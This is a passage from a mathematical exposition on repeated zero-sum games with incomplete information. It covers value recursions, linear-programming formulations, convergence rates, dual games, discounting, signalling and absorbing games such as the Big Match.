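Let a be the probability that the state is 1 and she plays Top. With level columns, a is also the probability that the state is 2 and she plays Bottom, and the stage payoff is a. Top then has overall probability 1 − p and moves the belief to a/(1 − p), while Bottom moves it to 1 − a/p. Swapping the names of the states and moves leaves the game unchanged, so V_T(q) = V_T(1 − q), and the recursion becomes

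V_{T+1}(p) = max_a [a + (1 − p) V_T(a/(1 − p)) + p V_T(a/p)],

where a can be at most the smaller of p and 1 − p. With one stage left she takes the largest a, so V_1(p) = min(p, 1 − p).

For two stages, inserting V_1 gives

V_2(p) = max_a [a + min(a, 1 − p − a) + min(a, p − a)].

When p is at most 1/2, the bracket rises until a = (1 − p)/2 and falls afterwards. If p is at most 1/3, the limit a ≤ p binds first and V_2(p) = 2p. If p lies between 1/3 and 1/2, she can choose a = (1 − p)/2 and gets (1 + p)/2. The other half of the graph is the mirror image. Dividing by 2,

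v_2(p) = min(p, (1 + p)/4, (2 − p)/4, 1 − p).

When the two states are equally likely, this is 3/8. The best a is 1/4, so Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/2 in both states. This hides the state completely at the first stage and gives a payoff of 1/4. At the second stage she plays Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, for a payoff of 1/2.

The informed player sometimes does better by partly revealing the state in the first stage. At p = 0.4 the best a is 0.3, so she first plays Top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2. This secures 0.35 per stage, compared with 0.32 if she hides the state until the second stage.

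For longer games at even odds, write q for the probability of Top in state 1. The recursion reduces to

V_{T+1}(1/2) = max_q [q/2 + V_T(q)].

Between q = 1/2 and q = 2/3, V_2 falls at rate 1/2, as fast as the first term rises, so any q in this range gives V_3(1/2) = 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, and v_3 = 1/3. Player 1 can still hide the state at the first stage, but she does equally well by revealing a little.

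With four stages, she should reveal a little in the first stage. Applying the recursion at other priors shows that V_3 equals 1 for every p between 3/7 and 4/7 and falls at rate 7/6 just outside that interval. She therefore chooses q = 4/7, and V_4(1/2) = 2/7 + 1 = 9/7.

| Stages | v_T at even odds | Hiding the state until the last stage | Best first-stage probability of Top in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
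| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| 4 | 9/28 ≈ 0.321 | 5/16 ≈ 0.313 | 4/7 |

### One linear program for the whole game

*A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (Ponssard, 1974) showed that a linear program can solve such games. The program's variables are one player's move probabilities, and the variables of its dual are the other player's. *The LP Formulation of Finite Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information* (Ponssard and Sorin, 1980) treats finite games in general.

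For the repeated game, let h be a record of Player 1's rows so far, and let β_k(h) be the probability that the state is k and her rows are h. The program is to

maximise Σ_h z(h), subject to

- z(h) ≤ Σ_k Σ_i β_k(h,i) G_k(i,j) for every column j,
- Σ_i β_k(h,i) = β_k(h) for every state k,

for every record h of fewer than T rows, with all β nonnegative. For the empty record, β_k is the prior p_k. The best total is V_T(p). In state k after record h, Player 1 plays row i with probability β_k(h,i)/β_k(h). The dual variables of the first set of constraints are Player 2's column probabilities after each record. The records can leave out his columns because they carry no news about the state.

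With two states and two rows, the program for a T-stage game has 5(2^T − 1) variables. For three stages, that is 35 variables, while a program with one variable for each of Player 1's deterministic plans would need over four trillion. But the number of variables in the smaller program still roughly doubles with each extra stage, reaching 5,115 at ten stages and 5.2 million at twenty.

The prior p appears only on the right-hand side of the program's constraints, so by standard linear programming theory the optimal value is a concave function of p with finitely many linear pieces. Ponssard and Sorin derive this property and its counterpart for games in which both players have private information. In Game B, v_T has two linear pieces when T = 1, four when T = 2 and seven when T = 3.

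A solver can avoid the enormous program by storing V_T as the minimum of a list of linear functions. Finding V_{T+1} at a given prior then takes only a small linear program for one stage. This works well as long as the list stays short.

### Where the normal distribution comes from

The general bound on v_T(p) − cav u(p) is of order 1/√T, and Zamir's game with matrices [3 −1; −3 1] and [2 −2; −2 2] attains that order. Mertens and Zamir (1976), in *The normal distribution and repeated games*, found the exact constant. As T grows,

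√T v_T(p) → φ(x_p),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and x_p is its p-quantile, the point with probability p to its left. At even odds x_p is 0 and the limit is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The general bound allows 3 here, more than seven times as much.

A bell curve is a surprising thing to find in a game with two small matrices of whole numbers. The recursion explains it. Player 1 can again keep the two columns level, by the same argument as in Game B. In this game she then plays Top and Bottom with equal overall probability, and the belief moves up or down by some amount a. Her payoff at that stage is also exactly a, so

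V_{T+1}(p) = max_a [a + ½ V_T(p + a) + ½ V_T(p − a)].

Consider T tosses of a fair coin, and let S_T be the number of heads minus the number of tails. Let M_T(p) be the largest expected amount that can be collected by choosing an event E of probability p and receiving S_T if E happens and nothing otherwise. Then M_T satisfies the same recursion as V_T. Let p + a be the probability of E if the first toss is heads and p − a if it is tails. The first toss contributes ½(p + a) − ½(p − a) = a to the expected amount, and what remains is the same problem with T − 1 tosses and probability p + a or p − a. Since M_0 = V_0 = 0, V_T(p) = M_T(p) for every T and p.

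The best event consists of the outcomes with the most heads, up to total probability p. By the central limit theorem, S_T/√T is approximately normal. For a standard normal variable, the integral of xφ(x) over the top share p of the distribution equals φ at the cut-off, which is φ(x_p) because φ is symmetric.

The coin tosses also describe how Player 1 plays. Suppose there are three stages and the two states are equally likely. In state 1, she picks a sequence of rows at random from the four with more Tops than Bottoms, and in state 2, from the four with more Bottoms. Averaged over the states, every sequence has probability 1/8, so to Player 2 the rows look like tosses of a fair coin. Player 1 secures 1/4 per stage with this strategy.

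| Stages | v_T(1/2) | √T v_T(1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.433 |
| 10 | 0.1230 | 0.389 |
| 100 | 0.0398 | 0.398 |

Sandomirskiy describes Mertens and Zamir's original proof as a very technical analysis of the recursion. *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* (De Meyer, 1996) traces the normal density to the central limit theorem for a broader class of games. A companion paper, *Repeated games and partial differential equations*, covers square matrices for which Player 1's optimal strategy in the average game is unique, uses every row and does not depend on p. If a certain partial differential equation has a well-behaved solution, the scaled gap √T(v_T − cav u) converges, and in some cases the limit comes from a normal distribution in several dimensions. Zamir's game belongs to this class because Player 1's optimal strategy in the average game is to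 play each of the two rows with probability 1/2, whatever p is.

### When the gap closes faster

*Incomplete Information Games and the Normal Distribution* (Mertens and Zamir, 1995) proves that, for two states and two-by-two matrices, the leading term of the gap is K(p)/√T times a suitably scaled normal density at its p-quantile. K(p) is either zero or the absolute value of a linear function of p. When it is zero, the gap shrinks faster than 1/√T.

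Game B is such a case, and its recursion shows how fast. Suppose V_T(q) ≤ K q(1 − q) at every q. Then

V_{T+1}(p) ≤ max_a [a + 2Ka − Ka²/(p(1 − p))] = (K + 1 + 1/(4K)) p(1 − p).

The bound holds for V_1 with K = 2. Each further stage adds 1 to K, plus a small remainder of 1/(4K), and over T stages these remainders sum to at most (ln T)/4. Therefore

v_T(p) ≤ p(1 − p) [1 + (4 + ln T)/(4T)].

At even odds and T = 100, the gap is at most 0.0054, while the general bound is 0.1. The gap is at least 1/(4T), or 0.0025, because Player 1 can always hide the state until the last stage. Revealing a little about the state lowers Player 1's payoff at every later stage in Game B, where u bends downwards, but not in Zamir's game, where u is flat.

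Player 1's total gain stays bounded, so the gap is of order 1/T, when u is 0 everywhere and Player 2 needs only a few strategies for the average game. Sandomirskiy extends this result to every game in which the graph of u is a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two states.

His main application is the bidding market mentioned earlier, now with one trader an insider who knows the asset's worth. In De Meyer and Saley's original model, where bids can be any real number, the insider profits from tiny changes in her bid that reveal almost nothing, and her total gain grows like √T. If bids must be in whole cents, the smallest change is a cent, so she has to reveal a sizeable amount to earn anything, and her total gain is bounded however long trading lasts. In the infinite version of the game, which Domansky solved, the price moves up or down one cent at a time until it reaches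 the true worth.

The gap can close more slowly than 1/√T when there are infinitely many states and moves, or when the players see only signals instead of moves.

### The dual game and Player 2's strategy

De Meyer's dual game gives Player 2 a strategy by replacing the belief with numbers he does know. In the dual game, Player 1 secretly chooses the state herself instead of leaving it to chance, and pays a fee z_k if she chooses state k. Let w_T(z) be the value of the T-stage dual game. The two values are linked by conjugacy formulas:

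w_T(z) = max_p [v_T(p) − Σ_k p_k z_k],

v_T(p) = min_z [w_T(z) + Σ_k p_k z_k].

The first formula holds because, if Player 1 chooses the state by a lottery p, her payoff is that of the original game with prior p, minus the expected fee. By the minimax theorem, she loses nothing by announcing the lottery. The second formula recovers v_T from its tangent lines or planes, which is possible because v_T is concave.

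The recursion for the dual game is simplest with totals. Let Z_k = T z_k be the total fee and W_T(Z) the value of the dual game with total payoffs. If Player 2 uses column probabilities y and Player 1 plays row i, his expected loss at that stage in state k is g_k(i) = Σ_j y_j G_k(i,j). Charging her Z_k and then paying her g_k(i) is the same as charging her Z_k − g_k(i), so

W_{T+1}(Z) = min_y max_i W_T(Z − g(i)), with W_0(Z) = max_k (−Z_k).

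This recursion uses only the matrices, Player 2's own probabilities and the rows he sees. He treats Z_k as the amount he can still allow himself to lose if the state is k. He plays as follows.

1. Find a straight line or flat surface that touches the graph of V_T at the prior and lies on or above it elsewhere. Its heights where each state is certain are the starting allowances.
2. At each stage, choose the y that attains the minimum in the recursion for the number of stages left.
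3. After seeing row i, subtract g_k(i) from each allowance.

This works because a strategy that is optimal in the dual game with these fees is also optimal in the original game, as Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton state. The allowances resemble the targets in Blackwell's method, but this strategy is exactly optimal for a known number of stages, while Blackwell's is approximately optimal only in long games.

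In the two-stage Game B at even odds, V_2 has a peak of height 3/4, so a horizontal line touches it there and both allowances are 3/4. Player 2 first plays Left with probability 1/2. If he sees Top, he has used up 1/2 of the allowance for state 1, leaving 1/4 for state 1 and 3/4 for state 2, and he then plays Left with probability 1/4. If he sees Bottom, he plays Left with probability 3/4. Whatever Player 1 does, Player 2 loses at most 3/4 in total in either state, an average of 3/8 per stage.

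As in Game C, Player 2 could not have derived this from his posterior. Player 1's optimal opening reveals nothing about the state, so his posterior after Top is still 1/2. At that posterior, every mix of columns gives him the same expected payoff against the row she plays next.

### Discounting

With discounting, the game after the first stage is the same kind of game as before, only with a new prior. The value therefore solves one equation:

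v_λ(p) = max_x [λ g(x) + (1 − λ) Σ_i x̄(i) v_λ(p_i)].

We can compute v_λ by inserting the zero function into the right-hand side, then repeatedly inserting the result. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − λ, so 459 rounds bring it below 1% of the largest payoff when λ = 0.01.

Player 1's advantage over the limit tends to be smaller than in a game of comparable fixed length. The quadratic bound for Game B has a discounted version,

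v_λ(p) ≤ p(1 − p) (1 + √(1 − λ)) / (2√(1 − λ)).

At even odds, the informed player gets between 0.25 and 0.2507 in the discounted game with λ = 0.01, and at least 0.2525 in a 100-stage game. The difference comes mostly from the last stages of the 100-stage game, when she can use her knowledge openly, since a discounted game has no last stage.

Discounting can make the value a much more complicated function of the prior than a fixed number of stages does. According to Renault, Mayberry proved in 1967 that for λ between 2/3 and 1, the graph of v_λ in Game B has a corner at every rational prior. Every interval of priors therefore contains infinitely many corners, whereas v_T has finitely many in total for any T.

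The source of the corners is a short formula. Suppose p is at most 1/2. Raising a by a small amount gains Player 1 λ times that amount now. It costs her at most 2(1 − λ) times that amount later, since the slope of v_λ is never steeper than 1 and the posteriors after both rows move. If λ exceeds 2/3, the gain is larger, so she takes the largest possible a, which is p. She always plays Top in state 1 and plays Bottom with probability p/(1 − p) in state 2. Bottom gives the state away and ends her earnings, while Top moves the belief to p/(1 − p). This gives

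v_λ(p) = λp + (1 − λ)(1 − p) v_λ(p/(1 − p)).

At p = 1/2 the value is λ/2 and the slope drops from 3λ − 2 to −(3λ − 2), so the graph has a corner. By the formula, the graph also has a corner at every prior from which the belief can reach 1/2. If p = m/n, the next belief is m/(n − m), and when that exceeds 1/2 the states swap roles. From 2/5, for example, the belief moves to 2/3, which is equivalent to 1/3, and from there to 1/2. These steps are the repeated subtractions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. From any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, they end with two equal numbers, which correspond to a belief of 1/2.

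### When the players' patience is uncertain

In practice nobody knows the discount rate exactly, so a strategy tuned to one rate may be a poor choice. In Game B, flipping a coin at every stage secures 1/4 however the stages are weighted. By the bounds above, this is within 0.0054 of the best possible in every game of at least 100 stages, and within 0.0007 in every discounted game with λ at most 0.01.

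This resembles the guarantee that Neyman proves for stochastic games with a uniform value, where one strategy is nearly optimal for all sufficiently similar time preferences. He measures the distance between two sets of non-increasing stage weights by the largest difference at any single stage. By this measure, the averages over 100 and over 1,000 stages are only 0.009 apart, although 90% of the weight in the second average is on stages after the 100th.

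Neyman also shows how to choose the strategy so that a small change in the weights changes it only slightly. For weights close to any given set, the player uses a strategy suited to the heavily weighted early stages and then switches to one that does well in every long game. Finitely many such strategies cover all possible weights. Where several of these strategies apply, the player draws one at random at the start, with probabilities that change smoothly with the weights. This works because, in a zero-sum game, choosing at random among nearly optimal strategies is itself nearly optimal.

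The uniform value is essential here. Neyman gives an example with no decisions, in which the payoff alternates between ever longer runs of 1s and 0s. The average payoff keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so two very long horizons can give quite different values even though their weights are almost identical at every stage.

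## When payoffs or signals reveal the state during play

So far the players have seen only each other's moves. Player 2 may see more than that, such as his losses as they occur, or less, such as an unreliable report of what Player 1 did. In a model that covers both cases, Player 2 receives a signal s after each stage with probability q_k(s | i, j), which depends on the state k, the row i and the column j. The state stays fixed. With one informed player, the "cav u" formula still holds and only the function u changes. With two uninformed players, calculating the value means solving a sequence of small games.

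### One informed player: concealing the state from the signals

When Player 2 saw every row, Player 1 could conceal the state only by playing the same way in every state. With other signals, she needs row probabilities x_k that give Player 2 the same distribution of signals in every state he considers possible:

Σ_i x_k(i) q_k(s | i, j) = Σ_i x_m(i) q_m(s | i, j)

for every signal s, every column j and all states k and m with positive probability. Such a plan is non-revealing, and Player 2's belief stays where it is while she follows it. The non-revealing value u(p) is now the largest z for which some non-revealing plan satisfies

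z ≤ Σ_k p_k Σ_i x_k(i) G_k(i,j) for every column j.

All these conditions are linear in the x_k, so one linear program still computes u(p). If no plan is non-revealing, u(p) is set to minus infinity, which prevents Player 1 from keeping the belief at p. Renault reports that Aumann and Maschler proved that the repeated game has the uniform value cav u(p) for every signal structure of this kind.

cav u is always finite, because at a corner (where one state k is certain) every plan is non-revealing and u equals val(G_k). With two states, non-revealing plans exist either at every prior strictly between 0 and 1 or at none of them. If they exist at none, cav u is the straight line between the two matrix values, which is also the value when both players know the state.

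In Game B with visible payoffs, no plan conceals the state. Player 2 sees the rows, so a non-revealing plan would have to use the same row probabilities in both states. If the plan ever uses Top, Player 2 can play Left and see a payoff of 1 in state 1 or 0 in state 2. If it ever uses Bottom, he can play Right and see 0 in state 1 or 1 in state 2. Every plan uses at least one of these rows. Both matrices have value 0, so the long-run value at p = 1/2 drops from 1/4 to 0.

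We can also find the exact value of this game for every length T. Suppose Player 2 plays Left until he has lost 1, then plays Right for good. In state 2 he loses nothing while playing Left, and in state 1 he loses 1 at most once, so his expected total loss is at most 1/2. Player 1 gets 1/2 in expectation at the first stage by playing Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. Hence v_T(1/2) = 1/(2T).

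The next table gives the long-run values at even odds when only Player 1 knows the state.

| Player 2 sees | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Player 1's rows | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Rows and payoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Player 2 sees nothing, every plan is non-revealing, and Player 1 can repeat her best one-stage plan for ever.

A non-revealing value of minus infinity means that Player 1 cannot conceal the state, which is different from being able to conceal it but earning little. Suppose Player 2 sees the payoffs in Game B but not the rows. Player 1 can now conceal the state by playing Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2, because every payoff is then 0. The long-run value is again 0.

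### A costly or unreliable look is enough

The condition for a non-revealing plan applies to every column, including those Player 2 would rather not play. Suppose that in Game B he sees nothing after Left or Right, but has a third column, Inspect, where he loses 1 in every cell and sees the row. Without Inspect, the long-run value is 1/2. With it, Player 1 has to use the same row probabilities in both states to conceal anything, and the value falls to 1/4. In a long game, Player 2 can inspect so rarely that the average loss from inspecting is negligible, and still observe the row as often as he needs.

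Noise doesn't protect Player 1 either. Suppose Player 2 receives a report of the row that is correct with probability r in every state. If Player 1 plays Top with probability x in some state, he sees the report "Top" with probability rx + (1 − r)(1 − x). Unless r = 1/2, different values of x give different probabilities, so a non-revealing plan must use the same x in both states. The long-run value of Game B is therefore 1/4 at r = 0.51, just as at r = 1, but 1/2 at r = 0.5. A solver whose estimate of r is close to 1/2 should not trust the long-run value for a game of moderate length.

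The length of the game matters more when players receive signals instead of observing each other's moves. According to Renault, when the signals depend only on the moves, the worst-case gap between v_T and its limit is of order T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for observed moves, and this order cannot be improved either. Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to 0.01 then takes a million stages instead of ten thousand.

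A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. In a game like Zamir's, Player 1 gains an amount proportional to δ per stage by letting her row probabilities differ by δ between the states. Suppose Player 2 sees her row only when he inspects, which he does in a share ε of the stages. After T stages he has εT observations, enough to detect a difference of δ once εTδ² is around 1. She can therefore keep up a δ of about 1/√(εT). His average loss per stage is of order ε + 1/√(εT), where the first term is the loss from inspecting. The sum is smallest when ε is about T^(−1/3), and the loss is then also of order T^(−1/3).

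If the signals also depend on the state, worst-case convergence is slightly slower still. *The speed of convergence in repeated games with incomplete information* (Mertens, 1998) gives an error of order (ln T/T)^(1/3). At a million stages this is 0.024, compared with 0.01 without the logarithm.

### How Player 2 holds the payoff to cav u

Player 1 secures cav u by a splitting, as before, and then repeats the best non-revealing plan for the posterior she has drawn.

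Blackwell's method requires Player 2 to see the rows, so he needs a new one now that he sees only signals. He can at best estimate how these signals are distributed after each of his columns. Perchet calls this list of distributions a flag. Player 2 can never distinguish two row plans with the same flag, so he has to guard against the one that is worse for him.

He takes his targets z_k from the new cav u as before. Given a flag μ, a state is possible only if some row probabilities produce μ in that state. He needs a single mix of columns that keeps his loss at or below z_k in every possible state k, for all row probabilities that produce μ in that state.

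Perchet proves by contradiction that such a mix exists. If it didn't, a flat surface would separate the vectors of worst losses from the target set. This surface would give weights q on the possible states for which Player 1 could secure strictly more than Σ_k q_k z_k at belief q using only plans with flag μ. But plans that produce the same flag in every possible state are non-revealing at q, so she can secure at most u(q) with them, and u(q) ≤ Σ_k q_k z_k by the choice of the z_k.

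To use this without knowing the flag in advance, Player 2 keeps a finite list of column mixes and groups past stages by the mix he used. Perchet's strategy ensures that, in every group containing a noticeable share of the stages, the mix was nearly right for that group's average flag. The average loss in each such group is therefore close to the target set. The overall average loss is a weighted mean of the group averages, so it is also close to the target set because that set is convex.

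Blackwell's own condition isn't enough here, as the one-matrix game [0 1; −1 0] shows. Suppose the row player wants to bring her average payoff to 0. If she sees the payoffs, she can do this by playing Top while the average is at or below 0 and Bottom while it is above. If she sees nothing, she can still keep the average at or above 0 by always playing Top, or at or below 0 by always playing Bottom, but she cannot do both. If she plays Top in a share x of the stages, her opponent can make the average x by always playing Right or x − 1 by always playing Left, and one of these is at least 1/2 away from 0.

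### Two uninformed players who learn together

Suppose that neither player knows the state and that after each stage both receive the same signal, which includes their moves. Their beliefs then always agree, and neither has private information to hide. As Sorin explains in *Symmetric Incomplete Information Games as Stochastic Games*, this common belief plays the role of the observed state of a stochastic game. The remaining issue is timing, because once a pair of moves reveals something, the players never return to their earlier belief.

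Absorbing games capture this situation. An absorbing game is a repeated matrix game in which some entries are starred. The players collect the payoff of each unstarred entry they land on and keep playing until they land on a starred entry, whose payoff then applies to every remaining stage. In 1974 Elon Kohlberg proved that every finite absorbing game has a uniform value. We can compute it as the limit of the game's discounted values as the discount rate λ goes to 0. For each λ, the discounted value is the number v that equals the value of the matrix in which each unstarred entry g is replaced with λg + (1 − λ)v and the starred entries are unchanged. The matrix's value rises more slowly than v does, so there is exactly one such v, and bisection finds it.

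Kohlberg and Zamir reduced the learning game to games of this kind. We assume that the signal is a fixed function of the state and the moves. At a given belief, a pair of moves is non-revealing if it produces the same signal in every state that is still possible. The solver fills in a matrix as follows.

- For a non-revealing pair, enter the average payoff Σ_k p_k G_k(i,j), without a star.
- For any other pair, enter the expected value of the game that follows, Σ_ω P(ω) v(p(ω)), with a star. Here ω is the signal, P(ω) its probability and p(ω) the belief after it.

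A revealing signal rules out at least one state, so each v(p(ω)) is the value of a game with fewer possible states. The solver can compute these values first, starting with single-state games, whose values are val(G_k). Because the signals are deterministic, each belief is the prior restricted to some set of states, so K states require solving at most 2^K − 1 games.

Games A and B with visible payoffs can be solved in one step. At even odds, Top-Left and Bottom-Right reveal the state, and the game that follows has value 0. The other two cells pay 0 and reveal nothing. This gives the absorbing game [0* 0; 0 0*], whose value is 0, so visible payoffs help Player 1 in Game A and Player 2 in Game B.

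### An example with three states

Neyman and Sorin (1998), in *Equilibria in repeated games of incomplete information*, work through a richer example, which they take from a survey by Jean-François Mertens. Three states are equally likely, with matrices

state 1: [0 0; 0 4], state 2: [0 −2; 2 0], state 3: [0 0; −4 −2].

Each has value 0. Top-Left shows both players whether the state is 3, and Top-Right shows them whether it is 1. Bottom shows them only the moves.

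Once the players have played Top-Left and ruled out state 3, states 1 and 2 are equally likely, and their average matrix is [0 −1; 1 2]. Top-Right would reveal which of the two is the true state and lead to a value of 0, so the absorbing game is [0 0*; 1 2]. Its value is 1, because Player 1 gets at least 1 by always playing Bottom and Player 2 keeps the payoff to at most 1 by always playing Left.

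If Top-Right is played and state 1 is ruled out, states 2 and 3 remain, with average matrix [0 −1; −1 −1]. Playing Top-Left would reveal which one is the true state, which gives [0* −1; −1 −1]. Player 2 always plays Right, so the value is −1.

**At the start.** Top-Left leads to a value of 1 with probability 2/3 and to a known state 3, worth 0, with probability 1/3. Top-Right leads to −1 or 0 with the same probabilities. Bottom pays an average of (0 + 2 − 4)/3 = −2/3 against Left and (4 + 0 − 2)/3 = 2/3 against Right. The game therefore reduces to

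[2/3* −2/3*; −2/3 2/3].

The 1998 paper prints the bottom row as −1/3 and 1/3. Sorin's later chapter has the correct numbers.

The value of the whole game is 0. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to 0 by flipping a coin, since both rows then average 0. If the players learned nothing, they would play the average matrix [0 −2/3; −2/3 2/3] repeatedly, whose value is −2/9, so the signals help Player 1.

It is hard for Player 1 to secure 0. She wants to play Top at a stage when Player 2 plays Left, but she can try only once. If she never tries, he plays Left forever and she gets −2/3. If he can predict when she will try, he plays Right at that stage and she again gets −2/3.

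Apart from a change of scale, this is the Big Match, which David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved in 1968. In their strategy, Player 1 fixes a whole number N and keeps a score m, equal to N plus the number of Rights minus the number of Lefts so far. She plays Top with probability 1/(m + 1)², which rises with each Left.

To see what this secures, let f(m) = −2/(3(m + 1)). Suppose Player 2 plays Left when m is at least 1. She gets 2/3 for good with probability 1/(m + 1)², and otherwise the score falls to m − 1. The expected result, with f standing for the value of playing on, is

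2/(3(m + 1)²) − [m(m + 2)/(m + 1)²] × 2/(3m) = −2/(3(m + 1)) = f(m).

The same calculation for Right also gives f(m). At m = 0 she plays Top for certain and gets at least f(0). At every later date, her expected absorbed payoff is therefore at least f(N), counting 0 if she has not yet played Top. Until she plays Top, the Lefts never outnumber the Rights by more than N, so her losses up to then total at most 2N/3. Over T stages of the absorbing game she averages at least

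−2/(3(N + 1)) − 2N/(3T).

With N = 9 and T = 600, that is about −0.077. A larger N brings the guarantee closer to 0 but takes longer to work. Neyman and Sorin recall that a player in such a game may have no strategy that secures the value exactly.

### Random signals

The induction on the number of states fails if the signals are random, because a random signal can shift the belief without ruling out any state. Neyman and Sorin illustrate this with a single decision-maker facing two equally likely states. The first row gives her a payoff of −10 in either state. It also produces the signal a with probability 2/3 in state 1 and 1/3 in state 2, and otherwise the signal a′. The second row gives 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and the third gives 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The last two rows reveal nothing about the state.

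After one a, her belief in state 1 is 2/3, after two it is 4/5, and after an a and an a′ it is back at 1/2. Her belief never reaches certainty, but if she plays the first row 100 times and then the row that suits the more likely state, she picks the wrong row with probability below 0.1%. The 100 experiments earn her 1,400 less in total than she would get from 4 per stage, which is 0.014 per stage in a game of 100,000 stages. She averages more than 3.98, compared with 2 if she doesn't experiment.

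Françoise Forges proved in 1982 that the zero-sum game also has a uniform value when the signals are random, provided they still include the moves. Sorin sets out the proof, which uses functions f that assign a number to each belief. For each f and each belief p, T(f)(p) is the value of an absorbing game. In this game, non-revealing pairs of moves give the average payoff, and revealing pairs fix the payoff from then on at the expected value of f at the new belief. Forges's theorem states that exactly one continuous function v satisfies T(v) = v, and that v(p) is the value of the original game.

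The proof also gives a way to approximate v. If Player 1 can guarantee f at every belief, she can guarantee T(f), by playing the absorbing game until the belief moves and then switching to the strategy that guarantees f. She starts from a crude guarantee u_0, which comes from pretending that some state is impossible, and then repeats

u_{n+1} = max(u_n, T(u_n)).

In the decision problem at even odds, this produces −6, 2, 2.67, 2.67, 2.96 and so on, rising towards 4. From the second number on, each round allows one more signal. The third and fourth numbers are equal because a second signal never improves her choice, since it either confirms the first or cancels it.

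Player 2 has a matching decreasing sequence. Suppose the two limits differ, and let δ be the largest gap between them. Some belief ρ has gap δ and is not a mixture of other such beliefs. A revealing pair moves the belief from ρ to points that average to ρ, some of which have a smaller gap, so the expected gap is then below δ. A non-revealing pair gives the same payoff in both calculations. Corresponding entries of the two absorbing games at ρ therefore differ by less than δ, and so do the games' values, which contradicts the gap of δ at ρ.

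Neyman and Sorin give another proof, which also covers two-player games that are not zero-sum. It uses the bound on the belief's total expected squared movement from the "cav u" proof. While the belief is well away from certainty about any state, each revealing pair moves it by at least a fixed expected squared amount. The players can therefore play only a limited number of revealing pairs, on average, before the belief comes close to ruling out a state. In the decision problem, each signal adds at least 0.0038 to the expected squared movement while the belief is between 0.1 and 0.9, and the total is at most 1/4, so the decision-maker can expect to receive at most 66 signals in that range.

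In *On Values of Repeated Games with Signals*, Gimbert, Renault and colleagues (2016) prove that a value also exists for any Borel payoff function if both players see a single public signal that includes the moves. Borel payoff functions are a very broad class of functions of the whole infinite play.

Players can also learn from the absence of a signal. *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (Wu, 2025) studies a continuous-time game in which neither player knows the starting position and both see all the actions. When a hidden running total reaches a threshold, a public announcement gives the current position. Until then, both players can rule out every starting total that would already have triggered the announcement. Wu proves that this game has a value under standard conditions on the players' controls.

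### When the signal leaves out the moves

In another class of games, neither player knows the state, and after each stage both hear either "nothing" or the name of the state. Renault reports that the maxmin and the minmax can differ in these games, so the uniform value may not exist. However, Sorin (1989), in *On repeated games without a recursive structure*, proved that v_T always converges, so the limit value exists.

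These games differ from the solvable ones because the signal "nothing" does not reveal the moves. The players hear the same signals, but each also remembers their own moves, which the other has not seen, so their information differs. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the players hear the state only if it is state 1 and they have chosen Top and Left. Player 1 thinks Player 2 will choose Left with probability 1/2. If she plays Top and hears "nothing", her belief in state 1 falls to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. If she plays Bottom, it stays at 1/2. Player 2 doesn't know which of these beliefs she holds, and he has his own private belief based on the columns he has played. The number of possible private histories grows with every further "nothing", and no common belief summarises them. Sorin's *On a Repeated Game with State Dependent Signalling Matrices* describes such games as lacking a recursive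 structure.

A small change to the three-state example shows how maxmin and minmax can differ. Suppose Bottom now produces the same letter whichever column Player 2 chooses, and the rest of the example is unchanged. The reduced game still has the entries [2/3* −2/3*; −2/3 2/3], but Player 1 can no longer keep the score m because she does not see Player 2's column.

Any strategy she commits to is now equivalent to a probability distribution over the stage at which she first plays Top, with some chance that she never does. Player 2, knowing this distribution, plays Right until the remaining chance of a first Top is negligible, and Left from then on. If she plays Top before the switch, she gets −2/3 at every later stage. Otherwise she almost certainly plays Bottom against Left forever after the switch and again gets −2/3. No entry is lower, so the maxmin is −2/3.

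If she knows the length T, however, she can pick her stage at random, giving each of the T stages and "never" a probability of 1/(T + 1). Suppose Player 2 plays Left at stage s. In units of 2/3, she gains T − s + 1 if she picked stage s, because the payoff lasts to the end, and loses 1 if she picked any of the T − s later stages or "never". These amounts cancel in expectation, and they also cancel for Right, where the signs are reversed. Her expected payoff in the absorbing game is therefore 0 against every sequence of columns. The limit value is still 0, and so is the minmax, since Player 2 can still flip a coin.

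Solving games of the "nothing or the state" type takes other tools. Mertens and Zamir (1976), in *On a repeated game without a recursive structure*, solved the first family of them, with two moves for each player. Until the players learn the state, they have nothing to react to, so each can choose a whole sequence of moves in advance. Mertens and Zamir therefore turned the repeated game into an auxiliary game that is played only once. To prove that v_T converges, Sorin instead approximated long games by games in continuous time, where a plan specifies what to do at each fraction of the total length. Player 1's lottery over T stages becomes a uniformly random moment between the start and the end, which she can choose only if she knows the game's length.

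## Each player knows a different part of the state

The state is now a pair of indices (k, l), drawn independently, k with probabilities p and l with probabilities q. Player 1 learns only k, and Player 2 learns only l. The pair fixes the matrix G_kl for the whole game. Both players know p, q and all the matrices, and they see each other's moves but not the payoffs.

If both players ignore their secrets, they repeat an average matrix, and the non-revealing value is

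u(p, q) = val(Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l G_kl).

Player 1 can split p to raise her payoff, and Player 2 can split q to lower it. In this section, cav means concavification in p with q held fixed, and vex means convexification in q with p held fixed. The order of the two operations can change the result. Convexifying first gives cav vex u, which is never larger than vex cav u, the result of concavifying first.

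### Four matrices for which the order matters

Mertens and Zamir published the standard example in 1971, and Renault prints its matrices. Each player's secret has two possible values. Every matrix has two rows and four columns, and one of the two rows contains only zeros. The table gives the other row and its position.

| | l = 1 | l = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Bottom row: (−1, 1, 1, −1) | Top row: (1, −1, 1, −1) |
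| k = 2 | Top row: (−1, 1, −1, 1) | Bottom row: (1, −1, −1, 1) |

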